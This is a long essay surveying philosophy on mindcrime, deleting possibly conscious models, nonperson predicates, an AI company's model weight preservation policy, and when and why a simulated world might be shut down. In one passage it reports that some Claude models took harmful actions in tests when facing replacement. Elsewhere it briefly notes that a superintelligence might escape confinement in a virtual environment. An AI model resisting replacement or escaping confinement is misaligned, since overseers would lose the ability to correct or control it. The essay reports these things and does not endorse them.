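The case for consciousness is strongest for models that predict people by resembling them. Yudkowsky imagines a model of himself that reports subjective experiences for much the same reason that he does. If the same inner steps lead to the report, someone who accepts substrate independence has little reason to deny the experience. He also asks whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient. If it isn't, a model could leave out most of what makes up a human and still be sentient. Bostrom and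 Shulman hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. This would rule out a simulated villager represented only by a walking speed, but it sets no threshold between her and a full emulation.

It is also unclear which property makes a mind count. Phil Goetz, commenting on Yudkowsky's account of mindcrime on the site Arbital, complained that it switches between "sentient" and "sapient". He pointed out that at least all mammals are sentient, while "sapient" just means intelligent. If the capacity to feel is enough for a mind to count, a detailed model of the villager's dog may count too.

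While these questions remain open, people could easily run conscious models without believing that the models are conscious. Saad estimates about a 40% chance that this would happen on a large scale with social simulations, if conscious ones become feasible.

### Does deletion harm a mind that lasted a day?

Yudkowsky calls erasing a conscious program murder, but that claim needs an argument. A simulated villager would never have lived without the simulation, so if she dies painlessly and without expecting it, it is hard to say what she has lost.

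This objection would also justify parents in painlessly killing a child because the child owed them its existence. Once somebody exists, we can compare their death with the life they would otherwise have had. Like the real villager, the modelled one may expect and want to see her daughter tomorrow, and the operator could have kept the model running. The objection is much stronger for a model that lasts two seconds and represents only a choice between two roads, because such a mind has no plans that deletion could frustrate. Yudkowsky regards the repeated death of conscious subsystems as less severe if they feel no pleasure or pain.

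A commenter on *Computation Hazards* doubted that simulating people creates them. On this view, simulated people already exist somewhere in the multiverse and a simulation only lets us observe them, so ending it just stops us from seeing them. This would excuse the flood planner only if every possible person already exists somewhere, which is a much larger assumption than any in the case for mindcrime. The commenter's view also conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's view that running a conscious program a second time adds experience.

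### A person, but not necessarily the same person

Mindcrime is easy to confuse with the simulation hypothesis. The simulation argument is about whether we might be simulated, so it concerns minds with experiences like ours, whereas mindcrime requires only that the model is a person. As Yudkowsky notes, the model's experience may differ from that of the human it represents, and the harm does not depend on the two being the same person.

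A very faithful model of a villager would presumably believe that she was that villager. A model that used less computation might have no childhood memories, a blurred view of everything except the road, and no belief about who she was. Her existence would be almost no evidence about whether we are simulated, but deleting her could still be a death. The objections to the indifference principle therefore don't apply to mindcrime, and someone who is certain that our own world is real has just as much reason to worry about it.

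### A test for what is not a person

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that a computer can apply to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for one that is. The flood planner would run only the models that the test cleared. Designers could combine several such tests and accept a program that any of them cleared, provided that none ever cleared a person.

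A trivial test that returns "don't know" for every program would never wrongly clear a person, but a planner that obeyed it couldn't run anything. A test could also easily clear a few simple programs. *Computation Hazards* gives the examples of squaring the numbers from 1 to 100, which will not simulate anybody, and a program that repeats itself after a short time, which is unlikely to be a person. A useful test would have to clear models good enough to predict how frightened people behave in a flood. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test, and his later pages on mindcrime don't supply one.

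To clear a program, the test has to detect that it lacks something every conscious program must have. This is difficult partly because philosophers disagree about what that is. If consciousness depends on living neurons, as Godfrey-Smith suggests it may, the test could clear every program on an ordinary computer. But a designer would need to be sure of that view before relying on it, because a single mistake about the models' design would clear all 100 million villagers.

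It is also unsafe to assume that a whole category of programs contains no people. Yudkowsky points out that even a simulation of gravity could contain a person, because an enormous system of moving bodies could work as a computer and run one. The same is true of any category that is Turing-complete, meaning flexible enough to carry out any computation. The risk is greater when an AI system is searching for accurate predictions. If the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling humans, the next most accurate method may be an odd one that contains a person in a form the designers never considered.

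The test might itself create a person. If it involves running a program and asking whether it feels conscious, any person this creates will already exist before the answer arrives. Bogdan Butnaru, another commenter on Arbital, noted that subtler forms of analysis could also produce minds, perhaps different from any in the program being examined. The designers would then need another safe test to check this one before using it.

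We also can't simply leave the problem to a more capable AI system. Yudkowsky considers asking a system to predict what humans would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought unusually likely to cause mindcrime, because the system may have to model the people doing the thinking. We would need to know what counts as a person before we could safely make the request. He suggests that designers might instead build systems that avoid modelling minds in detail. This would suit some tasks, but not a request to predict the engineer.

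Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may have to monitor harms that occur entirely within an AI system's private thought. They describe a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports any crime, and then discards its memories to protect the owner's privacy. Such an inspector could catch an operator who knowingly hides minds, but it would be no better than anyone else at recognising a mind in an unfamiliar form.

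### Keeping what might be somebody

An operator who does not know whether a program is a mind can still avoid destroying it irreversibly by storing its state, so that it can be resumed later. Yudkowsky suggests this for a system that helps us to understand consciousness, which would store the possible people it computes and keep them happy, or at least free of suffering.

Bostrom and Shulman propose storing enough information about the most advanced current AI systems to reconstruct them later, so that somebody could revive them and improve their existence. Ideally, the developer would save the full state at every step, but Bostrom and Shulman think this is probably too expensive and would settle for the full state of each running copy when it ends. If even that costs too much, the developer could keep whatever is needed to recompute the final state exactly, including the trained model, training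 data, random seeds and users' keystrokes. They suggest that spending around 0.1% of the system's budget on such storage may be reasonable.

In the flood example, saving the planner's final state would preserve almost none of the villagers, because the program clears them from memory after each plan. Saving the program, the 100 starting states, the list of plans and the random seeds would let someone recreate any of the 100 million villagers, but only by running her day again, flood included. If a second run adds experience, each recreation would add another day of terror. Saving each villager's final state would avoid this, but if the planner cost $1 million to run, spending 0.1% of that on storage would allow only a thousandth of a cent per villager.

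One AI company has adopted a limited policy of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the announced steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

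Possible harm to the models is only one of Anthropic's reasons, and the one it calls most speculative. Others are that some users are attached to old models, that these models are useful for research, and that some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and records its preferences, but does not commit to acting on them.

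Preserving a model does not keep it running. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), the company said it remained uncertain about the moral status of its models and was not promising to keep every future model available.

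How much the policy protects depends on what counts as the mind. If it is the trained model, the weights preserve it, but if each conversation is a separate subject, the weights alone preserve none of them, because they don't record what happened in conversations. They also don't record any model of a person that a system formed while working out an answer and then discarded. The guarantee would also lapse if the company failed.

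## How does the purpose of a simulation affect when it is stopped?

The reason for deliberately ending a simulation depends on what the simulation was for. In March 2001 the members of an internet mailing list discussed what simulators would do once the people inside a simulation became very advanced. In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Bostrom (2001) thought that they would often end it at that stage because running it would by then take a lot of resources. The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in the same thread, quotes a message in which Robert Bradbury asked what would follow if the simulators wanted to see how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn" when their technology takes off. Those simulators would have good reason to keep the simulation running.

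Every forecast that a simulation will be stopped rests on an assumption about its purpose, even if nobody states it. It also assumes that the simulator would respond to a problem by ending the simulation, when there are other options. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that a simulator who was short of computing power could stop the inhabitants from using so much of it, or end their civilisation but let the people in it live. If the inhabitants noticed a fault, the simulator could edit their memories or restart from a saved record.

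### Six events that could end a simulation

Saad lists six events that might lead a simulator to end our world, if it is simulated, and one is excess computation. Programmers often write software that halts before it uses up a machine's resources. Simulators with finite computers would have the same reason to save computing power, for instance by leaving out microscopic detail that no inhabitant observes, and Saad sees reason to think they would add a halting rule too. We might then trigger that rule by doing something that needs a huge amount of computation.

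Overload depends less on purpose than the other triggers do, because simulators have limited computing power whether they are studying history or playing a game. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) ranks overload as the most probable cause of termination. Its example is the Bitcoin network, which it says performed about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second in 2019 and could not easily be approximated. But the paper also cites estimates that a human mind takes between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. On the lower estimate, eight billion minds need about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so Bitcoin adds only about 1% to the computation, and on the higher estimate it adds almost nothing. Bitcoin would be a heavy burden only if the simulator ran very few people in detail, and the simulator could then probably show those people a plausible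 screen without simulating the network.

A simulator might also end a simulation for moral reasons. Ending it would be a catastrophe, so Saad presumes that such a simulator would be trying to prevent another great evil, such as suffering. If so, our risk of extinction is higher than we would otherwise think, and our risk of lasting misery is lower.

If we live in a simulation, our history is some evidence that suffering does not easily lead the simulator to stop it. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that any simulator who allowed the Holocaust and the slow deaths of sick children is probably cruel or grossly irresponsible. Turchin and colleagues argue that most benevolent simulators would refuse to rerun a history like ours, so whoever does run it is more likely to be indifferent. They allow one exception, a kind simulator who switches off people's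 experience during the worst pain and gives them false memories of it. Our simulator, if we have one, did not end the world in 1945, but it might still do so if suffering reached some higher level.

Saad's next trigger for shutdown is the rise of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could safely confine such a system to a virtual environment, since it might find an unanticipated escape. Simulators might have the same worry about a superintelligence in our world, and might end the simulation when one appeared or became likely. If so, even progress towards building one would increase the risk of shutdown. Saad adds that a superintelligence might reduce other risks, including other risks of shutdown.

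Loss of interest could end a simulation run for research or entertainment, assuming the simulator switches it off. Turchin and colleagues include abandoned simulations in their classification, which keep running after their creator has lost interest. If running costs are low, a bored simulator may neglect the simulation instead of stopping it, and its inhabitants would then be exposed to accidents on a computer that nobody maintains.

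If a simulation is a game, it might end when a player wins. Saad calls this "defeat in victory". The inhabitants could end their own world by achieving something they badly wanted, without knowing that it was the winning condition. For example, if the goal of the game is to save the world from a catastrophe, the simulation could stop once they have prevented it.

The last of the six is awareness. If the inhabitants discover they are simulated, they may spoil an experiment meant to show how unsimulated civilisations develop. Mark Walker, whom Hanson (2001) quotes in the same thread, observed that this depends on the experimenters' motivations. A gamer, or a simulator who wanted to revive the dead, might not mind.

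### What the inhabitants could do about it

The table compares seven purposes. The right-hand column assumes that the inhabitants know or correctly guess what their simulation is for, though they usually would not.

| Purpose | What would end the simulation | Could the inhabitants influence this? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical research | The period under study is over, or events no longer resemble real history | A little, by behaving as unsimulated people would. They cannot lengthen the study |
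| Research on how civilisations fail | The civilisation collapses, or clearly survives | They can try to survive, but success may also end the study |
| Entertainment | The audience gets bored | Yes, if they know the audience's tastes |
| Gaming | A player wins, loses or quits | They could avoid the winning condition, but could not stop a player from leaving |
| Commerce | Income no longer covers costs, or the operator finds a better use for the machines | Hardly, unless they have some power over the operator |
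| Resurrection | The simulated lives have run their course, and the simulator moves the minds elsewhere | They have little need to |
| AI testing | The test gives its result, or the AI system looks dangerous | They could delay building the system, but a stalled test might end too |

In some rows, the inhabitants' best choice under one purpose would be their worst under another. People in a simulation for entertainment should make their history dramatic, while people in a historical study should act as they would have anyway. People in a test of advanced AI might gain time by building it slowly, but in a simulation for entertainment, the same delay might lead an impatient audience to stop the simulation sooner.

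Unlike the other simulations in the table, a commercial one may be stopped for reasons unrelated to what happens inside it. Katsamakas describes three ways to run a simulated universe as a business. An organisation could run it as an internal project, perhaps for teaching, historical research or a museum exhibit. It could also sell access to clients as a service, or build a platform where other firms offer their own content to users. An internal project must be justified to whoever pays for it, and a service or platform needs customers. Katsamakas expects that competition between platforms could leave a single winner, so a simulation full of thriving people might close because a rival attracted more users. An operator who dislikes the results could also restart the simulation under different rules or use the machines for another simulation.

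Saad's list of triggers doesn't quite cover bankruptcy. Loss of interest comes closest, but an operator can go bankrupt while its customers are still interested. Commerce could also prolong a simulation. Katsamakas suggests that a project might become a service once its value is clear, and that an operator could sell the data it collects. A simulation might then keep running after it had answered its original research question, because people would pay to visit it.

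If we are a simulation's product, we can't read the operator's financial accounts. People who upload themselves could read them, and could insist on a contract that requires a failing operator to hand the society over to someone else. Such a contract would protect them against the end of a project much better than good behaviour would.

Katsamakas also argues that fifteen billion years would be unproductively long for a project, so the age of our universe may be evidence against this version of the simulation hypothesis. That argument is weak because it assumes the operator has to wait as long as the time that passes inside the simulation. A fast enough host could simulate those years in an afternoon, or the operator could have started the simulation recently with a universe that already looked old.

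### From likely purposes to an early end

Turchin and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to predict when our world would end if it were a simulation, based on the simulation's purpose. They argue that our simulators, if we have any, are probably aliens rather than our descendants. In a large enough universe, many civilisations could simulate beings like us, even if humanity died out before building any simulations.

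They then sort simulations by goal and guess how many each goal would require. A simulator might need between ten and a few thousand virtual worlds to confine a newly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. A few might be enough to train an AI system on simulated data.

Two of the goals matter most for Turchin and colleagues' conclusion. One is to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a civilisation sees no others. In a "Fermi simulation", an alien civilisation simulates many civilisations under different starting conditions and records how often each kind destroys itself. Turchin and colleagues think any intelligent species would want an answer, because whatever destroyed the others might destroy it too.

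In a "singularity simulation", an advanced AI system studies how systems like itself come into being. The "singularity" is the arrival of AI that can improve itself. One motive is to learn what other AI systems might exist elsewhere in the universe. Another is to deter hostile ones. If there are enough simulated copies of every potentially hostile AI system, a real one cannot tell whether it is in a test, and may behave well in case it is. Turchin and colleagues suggest this could take trillions of simulations.

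Their list also includes entertainment, since most simulations people make today are films, books and games, though they say that most human lives are too boring to make a good game. Finally, a benevolent AI system might run a resurrection simulation. It would start from the records dead people left behind, simulate the past to recreate their minds, and fill the gaps at random. Each person would live through a life like their original one and then wake up somewhere better.

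In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin and colleagues conclude that all the most probable types of simulation except resurrection simulations are likely to end within hundreds of years or less. An online summary of the paper gives three conditions, any one of which would end our simulation. The simulation may reach a global catastrophe it was meant to model. It may achieve its goal, which probably concerns the origin of our AI. Or, soon after strong AI appears, the inhabitants may start running their own simulations, which would greatly increase the demand for computing.

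### Which premises carry the conclusion?

The first of those conditions is not a termination, because a simulated nuclear war can kill everyone without the simulator stopping anything. Turchin and colleagues recognise the difference but consider it unimportant to the inhabitants, which is fair. However, part of the danger they predict is then the ordinary danger of nuclear war and engineered disease. The simulation hypothesis adds only the claim that someone chose our starting conditions because they often lead to disaster.

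The second condition depends on the premise that a simulator stops the simulation once its task is done. This is plausible for most tasks, and Turchin and colleagues are right that few would require a simulation to last until the stars burn out. But the premise implies an end within centuries only if the task concerns our own period. They rely on the Fermi and singularity goals for this, since both make the present century the period of interest.

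A Fermi simulation, run to find out why we see no alien civilisations, might have to continue long after a civilisation's dangerous century. The simulator has to find out whether the civilisations that survive that century go on to settle the galaxy, which could take them millions of years. Turchin and colleagues argue, however, that the natural stopping point is shortly after self-improving AI appears, because stopping earlier would miss the most interesting data and continuing long afterwards would take enormous resources.

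The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much computing power it would take to simulate what comes next. It is least secure if simulators can cap that amount by limiting the simulated civilisation's own computing power, as Bostrom says they can. A cap would distort a study of what advanced civilisations do with their computers, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether such civilisations survive. The later argument about nested simulations, which Greene developed most fully, concerns how simulators would treat this demand for computing power.

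Turchin and colleagues also argue that simulations needing fewer resources should outnumber those needing more, and that shorter simulations need fewer. They count simulations rather than the people inside them, so a simulation of one person for one day counts as much as a simulation of a whole planet for a thousand years.

Their remaining support is a version of the doomsday argument, which estimates how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. Suppose that our present moment is a random one from the whole duration of the simulation. The share of that duration already behind us is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The future will be more than *k* times as long as the past if that share is below 1/(1 + *k*), so the probability of this is

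1/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1 the probability is one half, so the future is as likely as not to outlast the past. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a Fermi simulation might begin around 1900, when the critical choices for our civilisation began. If we are in a simulation that began then, it has run for about 126 years and has an even chance of ending within another 126. The chance that it continues for more than nine times as long as it has already run, or about another 1,130 years, is 10%.

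These figures depend almost entirely on the starting date. If the simulation began with the first cities about 5,000 years ago, it has an even chance of ending within the next 5,000 years, but if it began with the Big Bang, that period is nearly 14 billion years. The doomsday argument does not determine which date is right, and the only reason to choose 1900 is the assumption that the simulator is interested in our technological crisis. The argument therefore adds little independent support to the forecast.

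Purpose also explains the exception for resurrection simulations. Turchin and colleagues say that these simulations will eventually end too, but that the simulator will save everyone in them. The inhabitants are safe only because the definition includes a simulator who cares about them and has somewhere to put them. A historian or a game company with spare storage could also save the inhabitants of its simulation. It is also odd that resurrection is among the most probable types, since Turchin and colleagues say that a simulator who did it correctly might need to do it just once. They suggest that a benevolent AI system might run many more, so that most people with experiences like ours would be in a simulation with a good ending.

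### Hanson's advice

If simulators have purposes like ours, we could try to give them what they want. Hanson (2001) argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* that people should base their decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might be living in. If someone thinks they might be simulated, and their actions would have different consequences in a simulation, that possibility should affect what they do.

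Hanson guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people make simulations today. He expects some historical simulations to be for research, but thinks perhaps the vast majority would be for storytelling and entertainment. For example, someone in the future might ask to play a famous actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from the windows. A simulated guest who wanted to live longer should make sure everyone had a good time and discourage anyone from leaving. Saving for retirement or giving money to the poor in Ethiopia would be pointless, because the simulation would end before the guest retired and would not include Ethiopia.

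Nobody can know that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks some lessons hold on average over the simulations we might be in. Most simulations probably don't last through all of history, so he thinks we should care somewhat less about the distant future and live more for today. He also suggests trying to take part in pivotal events, and perhaps trying to keep an interesting event from ending. He advises being entertaining, keeping famous people happy in case a simulator is playing one of them, and making our world look likely to become rich, since the simulators' own past presumably led to riches. If simulators like to reward and punish people, he thinks we should live in ways they would find praiseworthy.

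Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that it depended too much on the desires of whoever runs the simulation. Hanson (2001) replied in the thread that the same objection applies to much thinking about the future, and that we should do our best with the predictions we trust most. Finney also found it encouraging that the world seems to be getting faster, more complex and more interesting, which suggests that the simulation is not about to stop. Hanson answered that this helps only if the simulator is interested in the whole world. Someone who had asked for a party might end the simulation when the party got dull, whatever was happening elsewhere.

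The case for being more dramatic depends on several conditions, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that we are simulated, a 10% chance in that case that the simulator wants entertainment, and a 1% chance that one person's behaviour would then determine whether the simulation continues. The chance that being more dramatic keeps the simulation running is then one in 100,000. But being outrageous or violent, which Hanson lists among the dramatic options, would almost certainly harm the person who tried it.

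The motives also conflict. An audience that enjoys violence and a simulator who rewards virtue would want different behaviour from the same person, and a historian would want that person not to perform for either. Bostrom says Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but are "quite weak", and that others outweigh some of them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals. Hanson claims only a difference "all else equal", so the two may disagree less than the essay's tone suggests.

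### Can we know what simulators want?

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would have a good reason to create simulated worlds like ours in large numbers. He argues that researchers could usually study something smaller than a complete world, limited to one place and a short time, and that creating a world with this much suffering for recreation would be "rather sadistic". He also rejects the economic motive in the film *The Matrix*, where machines use humans as a power source, because the machines would use more energy feeding people than they got from them.

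Godfrey-Smith thinks that defenders of the simulation argument concede more than they seem to when they reply that simulators might have some motive we haven't thought of. The argument is supposed to show that our ordinary picture of the world predicts many simulated minds. Each time its defenders have to appeal to an unknown motive, that prediction depends less on what we know.

Chalmers replies that future people would have an obvious motive to run simulations, because they would use them for science, engineering and prediction, as people do today. If simulating whole universes became easy, scientists could vary the laws of nature and learn which kinds of universe are possible. Ethics, expense or lack of interest might still prevent this, but Chalmers already allows for lack of motive as one of the sim blockers in his version of the simulation argument. He offered his two 10% chances, one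 for feasibility and one for motive, as figures that even Godfrey-Smith should accept.

In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) would give a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible in a broad sense. But he considers it extremely unlikely, far below 1%, that anyone would find it feasible and worthwhile to create billions of people with all their everyday experiences, such as hot showers and skateboard crashes. He adds that feasibility and motive are connected, since a harder project needs a more committed simulator.

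Chalmers has the stronger argument about whether we should take the simulation hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith shows that the familiar motives for running simulations are weaker than they look, but it is hard to be nearly certain that no civilisation with cheap computers would ever have a motive. Chalmers's reply helps much less in predicting when simulators would stop our simulation, because for that we need to know which motive they have. Concluding that there may be many simulations requires only that they have some motive. The physicist who varies the laws of nature, for example, might never notice that the universe contained people, and only two of Saad's triggers, excess computation and loss of interest, would clearly apply.

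Godfrey-Smith also raises an objection that applies directly to forecasts like those of Turchin and colleagues. He asks why, if we suspect that hidden agents control our memories and background knowledge, we should trust that knowledge when we guess what the agents want. Chalmers answers that most of our beliefs are still true in an ordinary simulation, because tables and history exist there as digital objects, so we need not discard what we know. That may save our beliefs about our own world, but the simulators' psychology is not part of that world. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He says that if we are simulated, we can know that the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, but he finds it unclear how we could estimate whether the simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives.

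Analogies with human historians and gamers support Turchin and colleagues less than Hanson, who was thinking of our own descendants. If the simulators are aliens, perhaps with different physics, those analogies lose most of their force. The best defence Turchin and colleagues have is that some goals would be useful to almost any intelligent species, and learning what destroys civilisations is plausibly one of them. This gives the Fermi simulation more support than a game, whose appeal depends on taste. It still does not show that the simulator would delete the inhabitants once the results were in, because a species that wanted the knowledge might also choose to keep its subjects afterwards.

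Schwitzgebel calls it reasonable to say that we have no idea why anyone would create an Earth-like simulation, what it would cost or how long it would last. But he points out that someone who holds this view and believes we are simulated can't be confident that our world is large and long-lasting. He puts the chance that we are simulated at only about 0.1% to 1%. If we are, he thinks we should give a substantial probability, which might be 10%, 50% or 90%, to living in a simulation so small or brief that many of our everyday beliefs are false. If the two probabilities are 1% and 50%, the chance of living in such a simulation is one in 200.

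## Would a simulated civilisation be stopped for building simulations of its own?

Simulated people who run simulations of their own might overload the host. Forecasts of termination based on this risk depend less than most on guesses about what the simulator wants. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, gave an early version of the argument. He expected simulators to prevent "stacking", or simulations within simulations, by ending each simulation at about the time the technology became widely available in it. He estimated that date as 2050 and called planning beyond it futile. Greene gives no date, and explains why a simulator might end the simulation even though other remedies exist.

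### From nested computers to a shutdown

Suppose a basement civilisation runs 1,000 ancestor simulations, and each simulated civilisation becomes advanced enough to run 1,000 of its own. Level 2 then contains a million simulations and level 3 a billion, and the basement computer has to run them all. Greene compares this to using your computer to simulate yourself working on your computer. The simulated computer runs a simulation that contains another computer, and so on, so the program never finishes. He calls this the hanging problem. Leaving out unimportant details doesn't solve it if each simulated computer simulates another. Even one extra level could leave little computing power for other simulations if the simulated computer were about as powerful as the real one.

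Greene thinks simulators might end a simulation whose inhabitants build their own, as programmers end programs today. Simulators could also write a rule that ends every simulation just before its inhabitants switch on their own. But if we put that rule in our simulations, we would have evidence that our own simulators had done so too. If we allowed a few levels of nesting before the rule applied, we would have to consider that ours might be the last level allowed.

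Turchin and colleagues mention that virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a whole computer, already run inside one another to a depth of a few levels. Instead of shutting down a virtual machine that uses too much, an operator can limit each one to a fixed share of memory and processor time. If a program inside tries to use more, it slows down or fails, and everything else on the host carries on. If simulators set such limits, a civilisation's own simulations would not hang the host computer.

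The nesting of simulations could end without anyone shutting one down. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) considers a civilisation that divides its computing power equally among a number of simulations, whose inhabitants do the same with their share. After enough divisions, people in the last generation can still write impressive programs, but they can never build a computer powerful enough to simulate conscious beings. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) similarly concludes that each level must be simpler than the one that runs it, or contain less.

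However, a fixed limit might be hard to hide if it made the inhabitants' computers stop working in a way their physics could not explain. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) describes a limit that the inhabitants could not notice. If simulated people start to use enormous amounts of computing power, their whole world slows down as seen from outside, but, as with a pause, nothing seems different to them. The simulators have to wait longer for results or add more hardware. The slowdown makes an abrupt crash less likely, but a researcher who has to wait a year for each simulated second may well end the simulation.

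### Altering the simulation instead

Greene accepts that a program could modify itself instead of ending. Programmers rarely choose this today because they find stopping and restarting a program simpler and safer, but he admits that advanced programmers might not share the habit. His main reply, which he calls the relevance problem, is that modifying a simulation might make its results useless to a historian who wanted to know how real people behave under real physical laws. For example, simulators could change the simulated laws of physics so that powerful computers don't work, or change people's psychology so that they never want to build simulations.

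This reply applies only to simulations run for research, so Greene has to show that we could easily be in one. To find out what caused the First World War, a researcher would have to run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends, while someone who only wanted to experience the war could run just one. Greene concludes that if we are simulated, research is at least as likely a purpose as entertainment.

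The relevance problem is a good reason not to alter a simulation from the start, but a much weaker reason to end it later. Suppose the researcher is studying the First World War and the inhabitants are about to build simulations two centuries afterwards. The data on the war are already complete, so limiting the inhabitants' computers or showing them faked results would not spoil the data. If the study extends into the period when people build simulations, ending the run also destroys the data the researcher wanted. Termination takes few resources and needs no clever programming, which may be reason enough for an indifferent simulator, but that reason has little to do with relevance.

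### Margaret's decision

Greene uses an invented case to work out what people should do if they think such a rule might exist. Margaret is a computer scientist who has written a program that can simulate her past life millions of times, with small variations. Each run takes a few seconds, and to the Margaret inside it is indistinguishable from unsimulated life. If a simulated Margaret chooses to run the program herself, her simulation ends. Otherwise she lives out a natural lifespan. Margaret would love to see the results, but she can't tell whether she is simulated. Greene assigns these values to the outcomes:

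| | She is in the basement | She is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | +1 | −1 |
| She does not run it | 0 | 0 |

Evidential decision theory tells people to judge an action by how well things would probably go, given that they had done it. Margaret and her simulated selves have the same reasons for and against running the program, so she should expect them to choose alike. If she runs it, the Margaret in the basement probably did too, and there are a great many simulated Margarets. Suppose this leaves a 1% chance that she is in the basement. The value of running the program is then

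0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98.

Not running it is worth 0, so she should refrain. The 1% is illustrative, and generous because it assumes only 99 simulated Margarets reach this decision for every unsimulated one, whereas the program runs millions.

Causal decision theory tells people to judge an action only by what it would bring about. Margaret's choice cannot change whether she is simulated. Let *t* be the probability, in her view, that running the program would end her existence. Running it is then worth

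(1 − *t*) × 1 + *t* × (−1) = 1 − 2*t*,

which is positive if *t* is below one half and negative if it is above.

But *t* changes as she makes up her mind, so each decision gives her a reason to switch to the other. If she becomes confident that she will run the program, she should conclude that the basement Margaret ran it, that she herself is almost certainly simulated, and that running it will kill her, so she should refrain. If she becomes confident that she will refrain, she should conclude that the basement Margaret refrained too, that no simulated Margarets exist, and that she is therefore in the basement, where the program is safe, so she should run it.

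According to Greene, some causal decision theorists accept that their theory recommends neither option here. Greene thinks running the program is plainly irrational, and compares the choice to a puzzle by the philosopher Andy Egan. In that puzzle, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people feel he shouldn't press it, even if he currently thinks he is probably not a psychopath.

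Margaret's values are also unrealistic, because she considers the results as good as her death would be bad. If termination is *L* times as bad as success is good, running the program is worth (1 − *t*) − *L*·*t*, which is positive only if

*t* < 1 / (1 + *L*).

The threshold is one half when *L* = 1, as before, and about 0.1% when *L* = 1,000. A more realistic *L* also makes the instability less important in practice, because Margaret has to be almost certain that she is in the basement before running the program looks attractive.

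### How small a risk is small enough?

We are less sure than Margaret that any such rule exists. Greene argues that this makes little difference, because it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that it would destroy us. He calls this the scientific-conduct premise. His example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before it opened, some members of the public feared that it would create dangerous black holes, but a safety group found no threat. Greene thinks that if the group had found a 1% chance of disaster, or perhaps even 0.001%, the work could have gone on only if the rewards were extreme and physicists showed that no safer research could bring similar benefits.

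By the formula above, someone who refuses a risk of 0.001% is treating destruction as at least about 100,000 times as bad as the results would be good. That ratio is not excessive if all of humanity is at stake. An anonymous referee suggested to Greene that the end of a simulation might be less bad than ordinary extinction, since conscious life would continue outside it and perhaps in many similar simulations. Greene replied that many cosmologists think even an unsimulated universe is infinite and full of beings like us, yet we don't treat that as a reason to worry less about extinction.

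The premise is most convincing when not running simulations is safe. Suppose ancestor simulations would add a 0.01% risk of termination but teach us enough about wars to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%. Refusing to run them would then make us less safe. Greene's requirement that no safer research be available partly covers this case, and Harris adds that shorter simulations without conscious inhabitants might provide the same knowledge.

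Applying the premise to ourselves requires a rough value for *t*. If there is a 1% chance that we are simulated, and a 10% chance that our simulators would then end the world because we built simulations, *t* is 0.1%, almost exactly the threshold for *L* = 1,000. If we keep the 10% but give the simulation hypothesis a one in three chance, as Greene says Bostrom suggests, *t* is about 3.3%, far above that threshold. If both chances are 1%, *t* is 0.01%, which is acceptable at *L* = 1,000 but not at *L* = 100,000. Nobody can estimate the simulators' behaviour precisely enough to choose between these figures, whereas the collider's safety group could at least study the physics of particle collisions.

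### Would running simulations show that we are in one?

Greene would object to starting with a 1% chance. He quotes Bostrom's claim that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, we would have very strong evidence that we were simulated, because we would know that civilisations can reach that stage and do choose to run them. So the risk would be greatest when we had to decide whether to run them.

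*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2021) disputes this with an example. Suppose that people in the basement create 100 simulated worlds, that people in each of those create 100 more, and that the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds in all, 10,000, or 99%, contain no simulations. Someone who finds that their own world contains simulations can rule out those 10,000, which makes it more likely that they are in the basement.

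If all the worlds have equal populations, the discovery raises the chance of being in the basement, as the example suggests, but only from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101, so the discoverer is still about 99% likely to be simulated. Someone who doesn't already know about the hierarchy also learns that at least one civilisation runs simulations, which was Bostrom's point. Thomas answers that if we are simulated, a laboratory in our world gives us little evidence about how many unsimulated people there are.

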